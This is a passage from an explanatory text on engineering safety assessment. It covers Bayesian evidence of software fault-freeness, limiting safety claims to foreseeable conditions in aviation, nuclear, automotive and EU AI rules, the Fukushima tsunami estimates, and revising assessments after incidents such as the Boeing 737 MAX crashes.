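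Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two better sources of evidence that a product is fault-free. The developer may have used the same process on similar products that proved to be fault-free, or the verification methods may have a known record of catching nearly all faults. Under the track-record formula given earlier, eight fault-free products out of eight would justify a 9/10 probability that the next one is fault-free. Since nobody can be certain that past products were fault-free, they suggest claiming "quasi-fault-freeness" instead, which replaces a failure probability of zero with a very small one. They acknowledge that the necessary data on development methods are not widely available, although some companies may have enough of their own.

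In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby proposed experiments to test a theory of certification that reasons from confidence in fault-freeness to a conservative prediction. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework for building safety arguments, relies on the same step, using confidence that a system has no faults to estimate its long-run survival. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often accepted safety claims have turned out to be wrong, and how badly. Such a study would provide evidence about how much starting confidence is justified, which affects the result most. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the worst-case probability of failure on demand is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ with 99 per cent starting confidence, 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ with 90 per cent and 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ with 50 per cent.

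### Whether future operation resembles the past

The formulas assume that future demands come from the same mix of conditions as past ones. If a car moves to another city, the assessor can add a belief that the new city is no more dangerous for it than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles the assessor would need in the new city after 69 million fatality-free miles in the first. An assessor who is certain of the belief needs none, one who is 99 per cent confident needs about 19 million, and one who is 80 per cent confident needs about 170 million.

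That last figure is more than the 69 million miles the first city required because the assessor stated 90 per cent confidence in the safety goal only for the first city. For the second, they have only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the first. Past a certain point, more clean miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second, because they make it look likely that the first city was exceptionally easy for the car, in which case the second could be worse.

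Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, assuming 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse. They support this confidence level by noting that adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. These shares make the belief plausible, but choosing 90 per cent is a judgement.

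The formulas also treat each demand as independent of the one before, but software may run through long easy stretches in which even an unreliable program rarely fails. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined an assessor who has some doubt about independence. As failure-free operation accumulates, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures is also consistent with unusually easy conditions. The smaller the doubt, the longer the calculation that assumes independence remains a good approximation.

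### Choices that only look conservative

An assessor who knows nothing about q commonly treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Strigini and Povyakalo call the initial conservatism of this prior "deceptive". It looks very pessimistic because it implies that a faulty system would fail on half of all demands on average, but it puts nearly all the doubt on high failure probabilities, which a short test rules out. If the assessor is initially 90 per cent confident that the system is fault-free and then sees 1,000 failure-free demands, this prior gives a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the next demand, about 350 times lower than the worst case.

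The earlier paper *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much more testing a conservative assessor can need. The aim is 99 per cent confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who considers all failure probabilities equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands. One who specifies only how much of that prior's probability lies below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴ needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the details of the prior that the second assessor does not assume.

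Assessors can also go wrong by reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. After 1,000 demands without a failure, q = 0.00104 is the worst case for the next demand. An assessor who uses that value to estimate the chance that the system will survive ten million more demands gets about 96 per cent. But with q = 10⁻⁶, a faulty system would easily pass the first 1,000 demands and almost certainly fail during the next ten million, so the chance of survival drops to 90 per cent. Bishop and colleagues warn against this mistake, but their own tables contain an example of it. They give 96.2 per cent as the conservative probability that the system is fault-free after 1,000 demands, using the prior that is worst for the next demand. Their assumptions in that example allow any q above 0.0005, and a value just above this limit would give only 93.7 per cent. The mistake does not affect their bound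 on the probability of failure on the next demand.

Less detailed records can also make a result more optimistic. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in an automated car that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. If the log records the type of failure, the assessor needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor needs roughly a thousandth as many. An assessor who knows the type can consider a reliable monitor that almost never fails in that way, which makes the failure stronger evidence that the monitor is unreliable. When the type is not recorded, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence.

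They similarly explain why, in Popov's comparison, a model that distinguished a car's operating modes sometimes gave more pessimistic results than conservative Bayesian inference that did not. Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the worst result only among priors that use the same evidence and the same model of how failures occur.

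## Limiting the claim to foreseeable conditions

A record of safe operation supports claims only about conditions like those in the record. An assessment made before a system enters service has a similar limit, because analysts cannot examine every environment, use and mistake. They therefore state which conditions it covers, usually the "foreseeable" ones, and claim that the system is safe under those conditions.

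### The risk outside the conditions

The restriction turns "this system is safe" into "this system is safe if these conditions hold". An accident in other conditions would not contradict the second claim, but the passengers would be no better off for that. If q is the probability that a flight leaves the stated conditions, the total risk per flight is

R = (1 − q) × r_in + q × r_out,

where r_in is the risk on a flight that stays within the conditions and r_out is the risk on one that does not. An assessment limited to foreseeable conditions gives only r_in.

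In the two-channel example, r_in is 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose that one flight in a million meets ice worse than the assessment covers, and that such ice disables both channels one time in a hundred. The total is then

10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁸,

which is ten times the target, and 99 per cent of it comes from the ice. If engineers made each channel ten times more reliable, the first term would fall to 10⁻¹² and the total would hardly move.

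| Share of flights outside the conditions | Chance of losing both channels there | Total risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |

With a one in a hundred chance of losing both channels in the ice, the design meets the target only if fewer than about one flight in 11 million encounters such ice. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, an airline would need about 33 million flights without an encounter.

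Engineers can reduce the second term by lowering q or r_out. To lower q, they can extend the assessment to cover the ice, or use forecasts and operating rules to keep aircraft away from it. To lower r_out, they can add strength or capacity beyond what the stated conditions require. The FAA includes such margins among its principles of fail-safe design, as an allowance for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". If engineers leave the second term out instead, readers cannot tell from the final figure that it is missing.

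### From "any foreseeable" to "the" conditions

American law used to state the boundary very broadly. Section 25.1309 required essential equipment to work under "any foreseeable operating condition". The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, replaced this phrase with "the airplane operating and environmental conditions", though the guidance still uses the word "foreseeable".

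In its 2022 proposal for the change, the FAA gave volcanic ash as an example of why the old wording was misleading. Ash clouds are foreseeable. In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines in an ash cloud near Java before its crew restarted them. Although the old rule's wording covered ash, the FAA had never required manufacturers to show that an aircraft could fly safely through it. The agency relied on forecasters and air traffic controllers to keep aircraft out of ash.

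The new wording is more honest, but it does not specify the conditions. The FAA's guidance does. Manufacturers have to consider the full range of speeds, weights and altitudes in the flight manual, including changes to that range in emergency procedures. They also have to consider weather and other outside influences that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and strong radio fields, but only up to the severity established by certification standards and precedent. A more severe storm is therefore outside the requirement, even if a meteorologist could predict it. The guidance also excludes sabotage from its definition of external events.

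### Accepted probabilities

The probability of 1 that analysts usually assign to fog also applies to other conditions that the aircraft is designed to handle, such as a landing on the shortest runway the manual allows. For some other conditions, the FAA publishes probabilities that analysts can use without further justification:

| Condition | Accepted probability |
|---|---|
| Icing covered by the long-standing standard | 1 |
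| Icing with unusually large supercooled drops | 10⁻² per flight hour |
| Gusts and turbulence at the structural design limit | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
| Tail wind above 10 knots at take-off or landing | 10⁻² or 3 × 10⁻³ per flight |
| Flight condition that requires a stall warning | 10⁻² or 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight |
| Flight condition that results in a stall | 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight |
| Fire in a cargo compartment | 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight |
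| Air colder than −70 °C | No accepted figure |
| Icing worse than the aircraft is certified for | No accepted figure |

A condition that is rare for one aircraft can be routine for a fleet. The thousand aircraft in the earlier example fly 90 million hours in total, so they would meet gusts at the design limit about 900 times.

Where the table has two figures, the lower one comes from studies that the Netherlands Aerospace Centre did for the FAA. The FAA prints both and does not say which to prefer. The two figures for stall warnings differ by a factor of 2,500. Suppose a warning system has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being out of order on a one-hour flight. Using the higher figure, the probability that the pilots need the warning and do not get it is 10⁻⁶, which is too high for a hazardous condition. Using the lower figure, it is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is low enough even for a catastrophic condition.

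Both results assume that the fault and the need for a warning are independent, and the FAA tells analysts to check that they are. A faulty airspeed sensor, for example, might both prevent the warning and mislead the pilots into flying too slowly.

The probability chosen for an operating condition can also determine whether analysts have to consider it in combination with a failure. The FAA generally does not accept a design in which a single failure plus a particular operating condition leads to catastrophe. However, analysts need not combine a single failure with a condition that is extremely remote (10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less). A stall qualifies for this exemption at 5 × 10⁻⁸ per one-hour flight but not at 10⁻⁵. Cargo fires are also rare enough to qualify, but the FAA still requires any single failure that disables the fire protection to meet the standard for major failure conditions.

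Where there is no accepted probability for a condition, the manufacturer must use 1 or justify a lower value with statistically valid data or service experience. The FAA wants to agree to the justification early.

### Failures that are "not foreseeable"

The single-failure rule is limited in a different way, by an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree will not happen. The FAA calls these failures "not foreseeable", and once it accepts that a failure is in this category, the failure no longer counts under section 25.1309. The exception also covers a part that could break only during an unrelated event that would itself be catastrophic, such as the loss of a wing.

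The ban on arguing for this exception with probabilities makes sense, because otherwise a manufacturer could escape the rule against catastrophic single failures by calculating a tiny failure rate for a critical shaft. That leaves expert consensus, which is harder to check. For most structural parts within systems, though, the FAA does not accept evidence that a part tolerates fatigue and damage as enough to assume it will never fail, because it may fail for other reasons.

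The rules on jammed flight controls show how much the wording of a boundary can matter. After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, the NTSB recommended that airliners be able to land safely with a control jammed at any deflection up to the maximum, unless the manufacturer showed that such a jam was extremely improbable. Under the rule that the FAA adopted in 2024, manufacturers must consider jams at any "normally encountered" position. They may leave out jams just before touchdown if they have reduced the risk as far as practical. The FAA's original proposal would have required them to show that such jams were extremely improbable.

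The FAA considers its rule a response to the NTSB's recommendation, but the rule covers less than the NTSB recommended. The FAA also exempted jams from the probability targets of section 25.1309 because it found calculating their probabilities impractical. Assumptions about people also limit a safety claim, such as Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to a fault on the 737 MAX.

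### Design basis and foreseeable misuse

Nuclear regulators are more willing to set the boundary with a number. In Britain, operators may generally leave a fault inside the plant out of the design basis if they expect it less than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards, the design basis extends to the severity that, on a conservative estimate, is exceeded once in 10,000 years. Over sixty years, a given hazard has a 0.6 per cent chance of exceeding that severity at one site. Across a hundred sites with independent hazards, the chance that this happens at least once is about 45 per cent. British operators therefore also have to look for cliff-edge effects just beyond the design basis and analyse severe accidents.

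A numerical boundary is only as reliable as the frequency estimate behind it. If a coast has 400 years of records without a wave of a certain height, analysts can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such waves occur less often than about once in 133 years. Records alone would have to cover some 30,000 years to establish the 10,000-year limit. Geologists can extend the records by finding old tsunami deposits, and analysts can model earthquakes, but both methods add assumptions.

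For cars, it is often harder to decide which human behaviour is foreseeable. The international standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera misreads a scene. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the manufacturer did not intend but which results from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a driver may stop watching the road because the steering assistance works well. The standard excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use.

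Misuse can be frequent enough to account for most of the total risk. Suppose an assisted car crashes 10⁻⁷ times per hour with an attentive driver and 10⁻⁵ times per hour with an inattentive one, and drivers are inattentive 5 per cent of the time. The overall rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 84 per cent of it comes from inattentive driving. A claim that the car is safe "provided the driver pays attention" would leave out most of the risk. After investigating Tesla's Autopilot, US road safety regulators reported in 2024 that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

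The European Union's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in much the same way, and includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk AI system must assess the risks of both its intended use and such misuse. But the Act's risk management duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users, so they can exclude even a likely risk.

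| Field | Who draws the boundary | Grounds for leaving something out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | FAA sets standards, manufacturer applies them | Beyond standards and precedent, or a failure experts agree will not occur | Accepted figures, statistical data, expert judgement |
| British nuclear plants | Operator proposes, regulator reviews | Expected too rarely | Fault data, hazard records and models |
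| Cars under ISO 21448 | Manufacturer | Deliberate abuse | Analysis of scenarios, tests, road data |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Provider, with an outside body for some systems | Misuse not reasonably foreseeable, or a risk the provider cannot reasonably reduce | Documented risk management, tests, data from use |

Carmakers and AI providers thus have considerable freedom to decide what counts as foreseeable. Developers of automated cars also limit where and when the cars may drive themselves, and they call these limits the operational design domain.

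### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had several times revised its estimate of the largest tsunami to expect.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Wave from the 1960 earthquake in Chile, as measured at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
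| 2002 | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a large earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m at the shore, up to about 15 m on the site |

The 2008 trial calculation was based on a 2002 forecast by a government research body. An earthquake in 1896 had sent a huge tsunami onto the coast further north, and the forecasters thought a similar earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench, including off Fukushima. They put the chance over thirty years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and about 6 per cent for any particular stretch. TEPCO's engineers moved the 1896 earthquake to the sea off Fukushima in their model and got waves of 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the plant's water intakes, with water reaching 15.7 metres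 on the southern part of the site.

Sand deposits also showed that a tsunami in 869 had run kilometres inland on the plain further north, and a seismologist on a government panel raised this with TEPCO in 2009. TEPCO asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the evidence further and kept the lower figure in the meantime. The company reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

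Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. A wave below that height might have flooded the seawater pumps on lower ground near the shore, but a higher one would also flow into the buildings, where most of the backup generators and switchgear were in basements. The 2011 tsunami was higher and flooded the buildings. The other two reactors stood 3 metres higher and were already shut down for inspection. One of their generators, which was cooled by air rather than seawater, kept working and supplied enough power to save both reactors.

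The shaking at three of the reactors also exceeded the design values, by up to about a quarter. It apparently did not disable the main safety equipment, although a parliamentary inquiry would not rule out some damage. The plant had a margin against stronger shaking, but its protection against water ended abruptly at 10 metres.

### What was foreseen and excluded

Few seismologists had expected an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 off that coast. The government had forecast a magnitude of about 8.2, and most seismologists thought sections of the trench would slip separately. Instead, several broke at once. It would be unfair to blame TEPCO for failing to predict the earthquake.

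TEPCO's own engineers, however, had calculated a similar water height from a much smaller earthquake. A 6 per cent chance of such an earthquake over thirty years is roughly 2 × 10⁻³ per year, or twenty times the British cut-off for natural hazards. If every such earthquake caused a meltdown, the risk would also be twenty times a common international target for severe core damage at existing reactors, 10⁻⁴ per year. No improvement to pumps or valves within the design basis could have offset that risk.

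TEPCO argued that the forecast was too uncertain to act on. The research body had rated its own confidence in the estimate as fairly low, and the Society's method did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima. Japanese courts have disagreed about how much this excuses. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. A higher court considered largely the same calculations and reversed the decision in 2025, holding that the executives could not have been expected to foresee the tsunami.

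The plant's planners had excluded other conditions besides large waves. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the head of the UN's nuclear agency, they assumed that a plant would never lose all electrical power for more than a short time, did not consider a crisis at several reactors on the same site, and made too little provision for a nuclear accident during a major natural disaster. Japan's 1990 design guide had explicitly exempted designers from considering a long power loss, on the grounds that workers would repair the power lines or generators.

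Each exclusion may have seemed reasonable by itself, but the tsunami caused all the excluded situations together. It flooded the generators of several reactors at once, on a day when the earthquake had cut the power lines and blocked roads. Judging each exclusion separately was the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two channels that share a cause. Aviation may be exposed to this mistake too, because the FAA asks analysts to combine aggravating factors only if they anticipate that the factors will occur together.

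The IAEA attributed much of this to a widespread belief in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted the belief, and neither regulators nor the government challenged it. Business Standard's *Japan under-estimated Fukushima tsunami risk* reports that the agency also found that nobody had fully examined some of the plant's weaknesses with a probabilistic assessment, which IAEA standards recommend. Such an assessment would have forced analysts to estimate, even roughly, the probability of waves above 10 metres.

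At Onagawa, a nuclear plant closer to the earthquake's centre, another company had built its reactors almost 15 metres above the sea. The ground sank by about a metre and the tsunami reached about 13 metres, but the main site stayed above the water.

### Who has to prove what

Some restriction is unavoidable. An aircraft that could fly through any ash cloud might be impossible to build, and analysts who had to consider every imaginable event would have less time for the likely ones. A risk excluded from one analysis can also be addressed by other means. The FAA could not define suitable evacuation scenarios for calculating the probability of harm from faulty escape slides and emergency lights, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests for this equipment instead.

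Narrowing the boundary makes the claim easier to support. Suppose 1 per cent of flights encounter storms, and a system fails once in ten million of those flights and once in ten billion others. The overall risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, slightly over the target. If the manufacturer excludes storms, the claimed risk falls to 10⁻¹⁰ without any change to the system. This would be legitimate if airlines kept the aircraft out of storms, but somebody would have to check that they did.

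A manufacturer or operator usually gains the most from a narrow boundary and has the most influence over where it lies, so it matters who carries the burden of proof. The FAA's default probability for weather conditions is 1, and the manufacturer needs data to lower it. At Fukushima, the default was the lower wave, and anyone who thought a higher one was possible had to produce enough evidence to change that default. TEPCO could respond to weak evidence by asking for more research, and the plant stayed unchanged in the meantime.

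The FAA's default seems better wherever conditions just beyond the boundary could cause a sudden, severe failure. TEPCO could have applied it without building for the worst wave anyone could calculate, by making the generator and switchgear rooms watertight or moving some backup power uphill while the experts argued. Either measure would have reduced the harm from a high wave without requiring agreement on how likely such a wave was.

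## Revising the assessment after incidents

Some of TEPCO's evidence about larger waves emerged decades after it built the plant. Most operators also keep learning about their systems from failed parts, near misses and accidents after the safety assessment is finished. Engineers are supposed to use this evidence to correct the assessment.

### From an incident to a revised assessment

An industry guideline for aircraft in service, SAE ARP5150, describes this work as a loop. The NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) summarises it in five steps:

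1. Engineers decide what to monitor and which values would cause concern.
2. They watch the reports from service for events that reach those values.
3. They assess each event and its risk, in more depth if the event is serious.
4. They plan a correction to the design, operation, maintenance or training.
5. They carry out the plan and evaluate the result.

In the third step, the analysts can compare the event with what they originally predicted. In the two-channel example, they assumed that the channels fail independently, each at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If airlines report 40 failures in a million hours of channel operation, the rate is closer to 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the probability of losing both channels on a flight rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, which misses the target. If one leaking pipe disables both channels, the channels are not independent, and correcting the failure rate will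 not fix the calculation. If a channel keeps running but sends wrong commands, the analysts may have to add a failure condition missing from their list.

A single event can outweigh a calculation, so the FAA does not accept a figure below 10⁻⁹ when experience contradicts it. Suppose a fleet loses both channels once in its first million hours. If the calculated rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour were right, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10,000, so an error in the calculation is much more plausible than bad luck.

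The FAA also lets the manufacturer use service data to relax the pessimistic assumptions it made when the system was new.

### Updating a failure rate

A common way to combine an earlier estimate with new data is to describe the analyst's beliefs about the failure rate λ with a gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ),

and its mean is a/b. Roughly speaking, the analyst believes as much as someone who has already seen a failures in b hours. If the system then fails k times in T hours, the probability of that record is proportional to λ^k e^(−λT). Multiplying the two expressions gives

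λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+T)λ),

which is another gamma distribution, with mean

(a + k)/(b + T).

The standby channel from the earlier example makes a convenient case. Its manufacturer had little data and assumed a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which meant a test about every 3.3 hours. Let a = 3 and b = 100,000 hours. If airlines then find seven failures in 900,000 hours, the new mean is

(3 + 7)/(100,000 + 900,000) = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

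and the interval could grow to 10 hours. There is still about a 5 per cent chance that the true rate exceeds 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, so a cautious manufacturer might stop at 6 hours.

The formula has much less data to use for events that have never happened. The next table gives three analysts' estimates for the loss of both channels after the thousand-aircraft fleet has flown its 90 million hours. All three start with a = 1, but their values of b are 10¹⁰, 10⁸ and 10⁷ hours.

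| Starting estimate, per hour | After 90 million hours without the event | After 90 million hours with one event |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

A thirty-year record without the event lowers the most optimistic analyst's estimate by only 1 per cent, because it adds just 90 million hours to a prior equivalent to 10 billion. The highest and lowest estimates still differ by a factor of 100. Conservative Bayesian inference cannot supply the missing data either.

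A strong prior can even outweigh evidence that ought to discredit it. Boeing had predicted that a cell of the 787 battery would vent once in ten million flight hours, but there were two ventings in fewer than 52,000. With a = 1 and b = 10⁷ hours, the updated rate is only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, while the rate estimated from the service record alone is 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than a hundred times higher. When the data are this unlikely under the original assessment, engineers should find out where the prior came from before combining it with the data. Boeing's came from cells in industrial use rather than on aircraft.

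### Accident precursors

Engineers can revise an assessment before an accident occurs by studying precursors. A precursor is an event that contains part of an accident sequence, such as a dangerous fault from which the crew recovers. Precursors happen more often than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner.

Suppose an assessment predicts that a fault will occur once in a million flights and that crews will fail to recover from it 1 time in 100. The predicted crash rate is then 10⁻⁸ per flight. If the fault actually occurs ten times in a million flights, the first million flights will probably bring about ten faults but no crash, since the expected number of crashes is only 0.1. At the predicted rate, the chance of ten or more faults would be about 1 in 9 million, so engineers can correct their estimate of the fault rate, probably well before the first crash.

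The same ten flights provide little evidence about the crews. If all ten crews recover, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of crew failure is at most 26 per cent. Such a record could even be harmful if people took it to mean that crews can always cope.

Precursor incidents are useful only if somebody connects them. Boeing 737s had a history of rudder anomalies before USAir flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. The FAA had raised questions about the rudder's servo unit when it certified the first 737 in the 1960s, but according to the NTSB nobody revisited them until an incident during a ground check in 1992. They were not adequately resolved until after the investigation of flight 427. That investigation also led the NTSB to revise its report on the earlier crash of United Airlines flight 585.

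### Four accidents and the records behind them

The NTSB's 2006 report covers flight 427 and three other accidents. The fuel tank of TWA flight 800 exploded in 1996, a worn jackscrew assembly failed on Alaska Airlines flight 261 in 2000, and the vertical stabiliser of American Airlines flight 587 broke off in 2001. The four accidents killed 715 people, about 60 per cent of all deaths in US airline accidents between 1994 and 2001, excluding the September 11 attacks.

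The NTSB considered the FAA's certification process sound, but found that it did not ensure that anyone checked the original assumptions against experience. The jackscrew, which moves the horizontal stabiliser, is a clear example. Its nut wears out if mechanics do not lubricate it. McDonnell Douglas designed the assembly for the DC-9, which the FAA certified in 1965, and the later MD-80 series inherited it. Alaska Airlines lengthened the intervals between lubrications and inspections without enough analysis, and regulators reviewing longer intervals for the MD-80 did not question the original assumptions about wear. The FAA had also classed the nut as structure rather than as part of a system, so nobody had assessed the safety of the whole assembly.

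This differs from relaxing the test interval of the standby channel in the evidence supporting it, though the two look much alike on paper. After the accident, the NTSB recommended that anyone extending a maintenance interval take the original designers' assumptions into account, support the change with adequate data, and leave a margin for maintenance that mechanics miss or do badly.

On Flight 587, the first officer moved the rudder back and forth so strongly that the stabiliser failed. Airbus and American Airlines had already corresponded about the airline's training, which emphasised using the rudder to recover from upsets, but neither they nor the FAA systematically reviewed the risk, and the assessment did not change.

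Poor records make such checks harder. The NTSB's staff first considered a statistical study of 55 certification-related accidents from 1962 to 2001. According to the presentation slides for the NTSB's *Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes*, the documentation they needed was missing. The 2006 report found that the FAA did not consistently keep the reasoning, failure scenarios and evidence behind its assessments. The NTSB recommended that the FAA keep these records, along with a list of safety-critical systems for each aircraft type, and write the ARP5150 process into its regulations.

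### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft flies at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

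Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that this classification depended on how pilots would react. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the problem, counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have prohibited a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it.

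Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off airspeed and altitude alerts and made the control column shake to warn of a stall. The test pilots therefore had a much clearer problem to solve than an airline crew would have.

The design also changed during development, when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016. According to the NTSB, Boeing checked the hazard again in the simulator and kept the classification. But the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a Boeing review which found that the company had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before the change and had not redone it. Boeing had identified wrong data from one sensor as a possible failure but left it out of that analysis. It had also judged repeated activation to be no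 worse than a single activation. Neither Boeing nor the FAA found that any of this broke the rules.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, as it had on the aircraft's previous flight. The different crew on that earlier flight eventually switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed. The captain told an engineer about the alerts for airspeed, altitude and control feel. On the flight that crashed, the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few of these movements.

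On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive explaining how crews should respond. By 3 December, it had also estimated that if Boeing made no further change, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives that lifetime as 45 years, while the House Transportation Committee gives it as 30. The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken longer than that in the simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

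The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, which it expected by July 2019. A rough calculation suggests why this could have seemed tolerable. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15.4 accidents amount to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 36 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. But most of those accidents would have happened to aircraft that Boeing had not yet built. At this rate, a fleet of 387 aircraft, its size by March 2019, would have had about a 2 per cent chance of a crash in the seven months before July.

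The calculation depends heavily on the assumption about crews. If half of them failed to recover instead of 1 in 100, the expected number of crashes before July would be about one. One of the two Lion Air crews that had faced the fault had crashed. Two flights are weak evidence, and neither crew had seen the directive, but the FAA had no comparable record to support its figure of 1 in 100. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, described in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* how he had once chosen the same figure for a different aircraft problem. He asked several FAA pilots, got hugely varying answers and settled on an average, a method he said "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

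On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the switches that cut off the stabiliser motor and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that they later turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after this crash.

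The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The crews on the two Lion Air flights and the Ethiopian one all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. In September 2019, after 346 people had died, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers examine every alert that could accompany a failure on all airliners, not only the MAX, and that the FAA develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots.

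The FAA issued a circular in 2024 that carries out an instruction in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. When analysts take credit for a crew's actions, they should now consider the information the crew receives, the complexity of the task and the response time. The credit should also agree with service experience and acceptable human factors evaluations. Analysts may still assume that the crew succeeds, so it is important that the evaluations are realistic. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was recertifying the MAX.

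The crashes also led to scrutiny of how the FAA estimates risk after an accident. HSToday reports that the Transportation Department's Inspector General found the agency's steps consistent with its usual process. Congress also asked for an outside review of the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) suggests, among other things, that data from the safety assessments done for certification could improve post-accident estimates.

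### The accidents behind the 2024 rule

The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety, which contains the limits on latent failures, also grew out of experience in service. The FAA explains that weak standards for latent failures had contributed to some accidents, incidents and other problems. The old regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. The agency also links particular parts of the rule and its guidance to NTSB recommendations, which came from these events:

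| Event | What the NTSB recommended | What the FAA changed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
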